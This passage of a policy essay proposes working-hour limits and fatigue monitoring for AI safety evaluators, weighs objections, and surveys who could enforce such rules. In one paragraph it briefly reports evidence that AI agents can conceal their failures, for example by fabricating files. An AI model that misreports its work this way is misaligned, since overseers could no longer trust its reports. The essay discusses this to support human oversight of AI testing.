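The 90-hour weeks that some AI employees have described are hard to compare directly with the 60-hour weekly limit on a pilot's flight duty. The pilot's limit covers only duty periods that include a flight, so a day of training could be added to the 60 hours. The 90 hours presumably include every kind of work, and they are people's own estimates, whereas airlines record when duties start and end.

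The 72-hour weekly limit for some nuclear plant workers is a fairer comparison, because it is not restricted to one kind of duty. A 90-hour week exceeds that limit by 25 percent. The illustrative rules apply the 60-hour limit to all work, which makes them stricter than Part 117 in this respect.

### A light fatigue risk management system

A company that limits hours still won't know whether people sleep in their time off. To find out, it would need something like a fatigue risk management system, though a full one would be more than a few dozen people need. A lighter version could combine records of working hours, short questionnaires about sleep, wrist monitors for volunteers, and reports from anyone who felt too tired to work well. A small group, including an elected staff member and an outside sleep researcher, would review the data after each release and tell staff what it had changed.

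The company would also need a way to find mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI agent's output to check whether the person supervising it notices them. Evaluation teams could also plant errors in test records, as long as someone removed every one before the company relied on those records. This would measure performance on a task closer to the real job than a reaction test is.

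Thirty people would be enough to answer some questions. If the change in each person's average nightly sleep from ordinary weeks to a sprint has a standard deviation of one hour across people, the company would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting an average loss of roughly half an hour. If it also gave each person ten planted errors to catch in ordinary weeks and ten in a sprint, it would have a similar chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 80 to 70 percent, assuming each check is independent. That test would require 600 checks, and staff would notice that someone was testing them.

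The data could not show whether fatigue changes release decisions. The experiment proposed earlier would need nearly 80 group decisions to detect a large effect. A company that makes six release decisions a year would take about 13 years to collect that many, and its models and methods would change completely in that time. Companies could shorten the wait by pooling their data through an outside body, as long as they measured the same things.

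Privacy is also harder to protect on a small team. If only two people test for biological risks, an average for their team reveals a lot about each of them. At the National Academies workshop, the psychologist Tara Behrend warned that monitoring can make workers behave unnaturally and so produce inaccurate data. An outside researcher should therefore hold the individual records and give the company only results for larger groups. Managers should never use the data in performance reviews.

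### Objections

Duty records at an AI lab would miss much of the work, such as an analyst reading logs at home at midnight. The company could track log-ins and test runs, but close surveillance would damage trust and still miss someone lying awake thinking about a result. Aviation regulators can't observe how pilots spend their time off either, so they limit the work they can see. Rules at an AI lab would at least stop managers from scheduling 14-hour days or expecting answers at midnight.

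The shortage of experts is a more serious problem. If only one person understands a test, sending that person home stops the work. But nobody else is likely to catch that person's mistakes either, so rest also matters more. Outside evaluators are few too. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports that METR has six people at Anthropic, and quotes Jacob Krell, a security consultant, who expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents. A company should train a second person for each important test before its duty limits take effect. The FAA gave airlines two years to prepare for Part 117, and IndiGo's cancellations show what can happen when an employer prepares badly.

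Limits can also force people to do the same work in less time, which may be why doctors in the ROSTERS trial made more errors on shorter shifts. In the invented sprint, the analyst loses 48 hours. Unless the company adds people, drops tests or moves the date, everyone will have to work faster. A minimum test period makes it harder to rush but does not stop managers from giving each analyst more to do. The company should therefore finalize the list of tests before the sprint, so that dropping one requires a recorded decision.

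A company that waits a week for new test results could lose a week to competitors that don't adopt the same rules. Limits on hours cause less delay, because they apply to a few dozen people. To avoid falling behind while it waits for results, a company has to start testing earlier or persuade its competitors to accept the same test period. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace of development in September 2026. That call does not commit any of them to limits on staff hours.

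Rested people can still make bad decisions. OpenAI's release of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o is one example. The 1986 *Challenger* launch is a less clear one. Barkett and colleagues describe the people who approved it as competent, experienced and sincerely convinced that it was safe, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident also raised concerns about managers' long hours and lack of sleep. Two measures would be useful even when staff are well rested. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies record safety objections, answer them in writing, and refer them to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to launch. Kroll and colleagues want organisations to reward relentlessly critical thinkers.

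AI systems already run many of the tests, and they do not get tired. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) points out that when a person and an AI system both check for hazards, a hazard gets through only if both miss it. In its example, the person finds 80 percent of hazards and the AI finds 70 percent. If their misses are independent, 6 percent of hazards get past both, compared with 20 percent for the person alone. If fatigue doubled the person's misses to 40 percent, the share that gets past both would also double, to 12 percent.

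The analyst's and the AI's mistakes may not be independent. A tired analyst who reads only what the AI has flagged will miss whatever it missed. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that agents can conceal their failures, for example by fabricating files. Automation therefore reduces the need for people to stay up running tests, but labs still need rested people just as much to judge the results.

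### Who could enforce the rules

US overtime law does little to limit working hours at AI labs. The Fair Labor Standards Act requires extra pay for overtime but does not cap adults' hours, and it exempts most well-paid professionals and many software specialists from overtime pay.

The EU's Working Time Directive limits work to an average of 48 hours a week, but employers can usually calculate the average over four months. Two 90-hour weeks could therefore meet the limit if the other weeks averaged about 42 hours. The directive's rest requirements limit sprints more strictly, because 11 consecutive hours off each day and an additional 24 hours off each week leave at most 78 hours for work in a week. But countries may exempt senior executives and others who control their own time, and may let individuals opt out of the 48-hour limit. The directive also doesn't cover staff in California.

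The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits companies that sign it to give evaluation teams adequate staffing and enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods. Both commitments also cover independent outside evaluators, although a company may rely on those evaluators' own assurances about their staffing.

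By that standard, the week that OpenAI's testers had for GPT-4o in 2024 was far too short, as were the few days that outside testers complained of in July 2026. Neither case necessarily broke the code, because the GPT-4o testing came before it existed and the outside testers may not have been doing the evaluations it requires. The 20 days are also an example, not a fixed minimum. A regulator could argue that a team working 90-hour weeks is not adequately staffed, but the code does not define adequate staffing.

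Companies do not have to follow the code, because they can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules, including by requesting information or recalling a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's law SB 53 may offer another route. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, as Stelling and colleagues explain. A company that wrote a 60-hour limit into its framework might therefore make the limit legally enforceable. Regulators could check a number more easily than phrases such as "as appropriate", which are common in existing frameworks. But it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a company worried about fines could leave the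 limit out or remove it later. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened their commitments in revisions.

Staff could report violations themselves. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees, lists whistleblower protection among the provisions of California and EU law. A state law requiring outside audits could go further if it let auditors see working-time records. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors have access to governance records, interview staff, and periodically assess a company's safety culture. An auditor with that access could compare the time of each signature with the signer's hours over the previous two weeks.

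Evaluators working inside the companies could do the same without a new law. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

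It is also uncertain how much these evaluators could publish about working conditions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic said this was not an accurate description of all its discussions, and that the evaluators it has worked with in the past decide what they publish. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text of reports. Either company could still treat staffing records as confidential.

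Employees may be reluctant to talk to evaluators about their hours. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the safety staff OpenAI dismissed blame their dismissal on their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. A company that wanted evaluators to check its duty limits would need to tell staff in writing that they may discuss their hours and fatigue.

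The evaluators need protection from fatigue too. A team of six that has to read a company's internal documents and design its own tests could end up working the same hours as the people it is checking. Its contract could include the same minimum test period and right to postpone signing.
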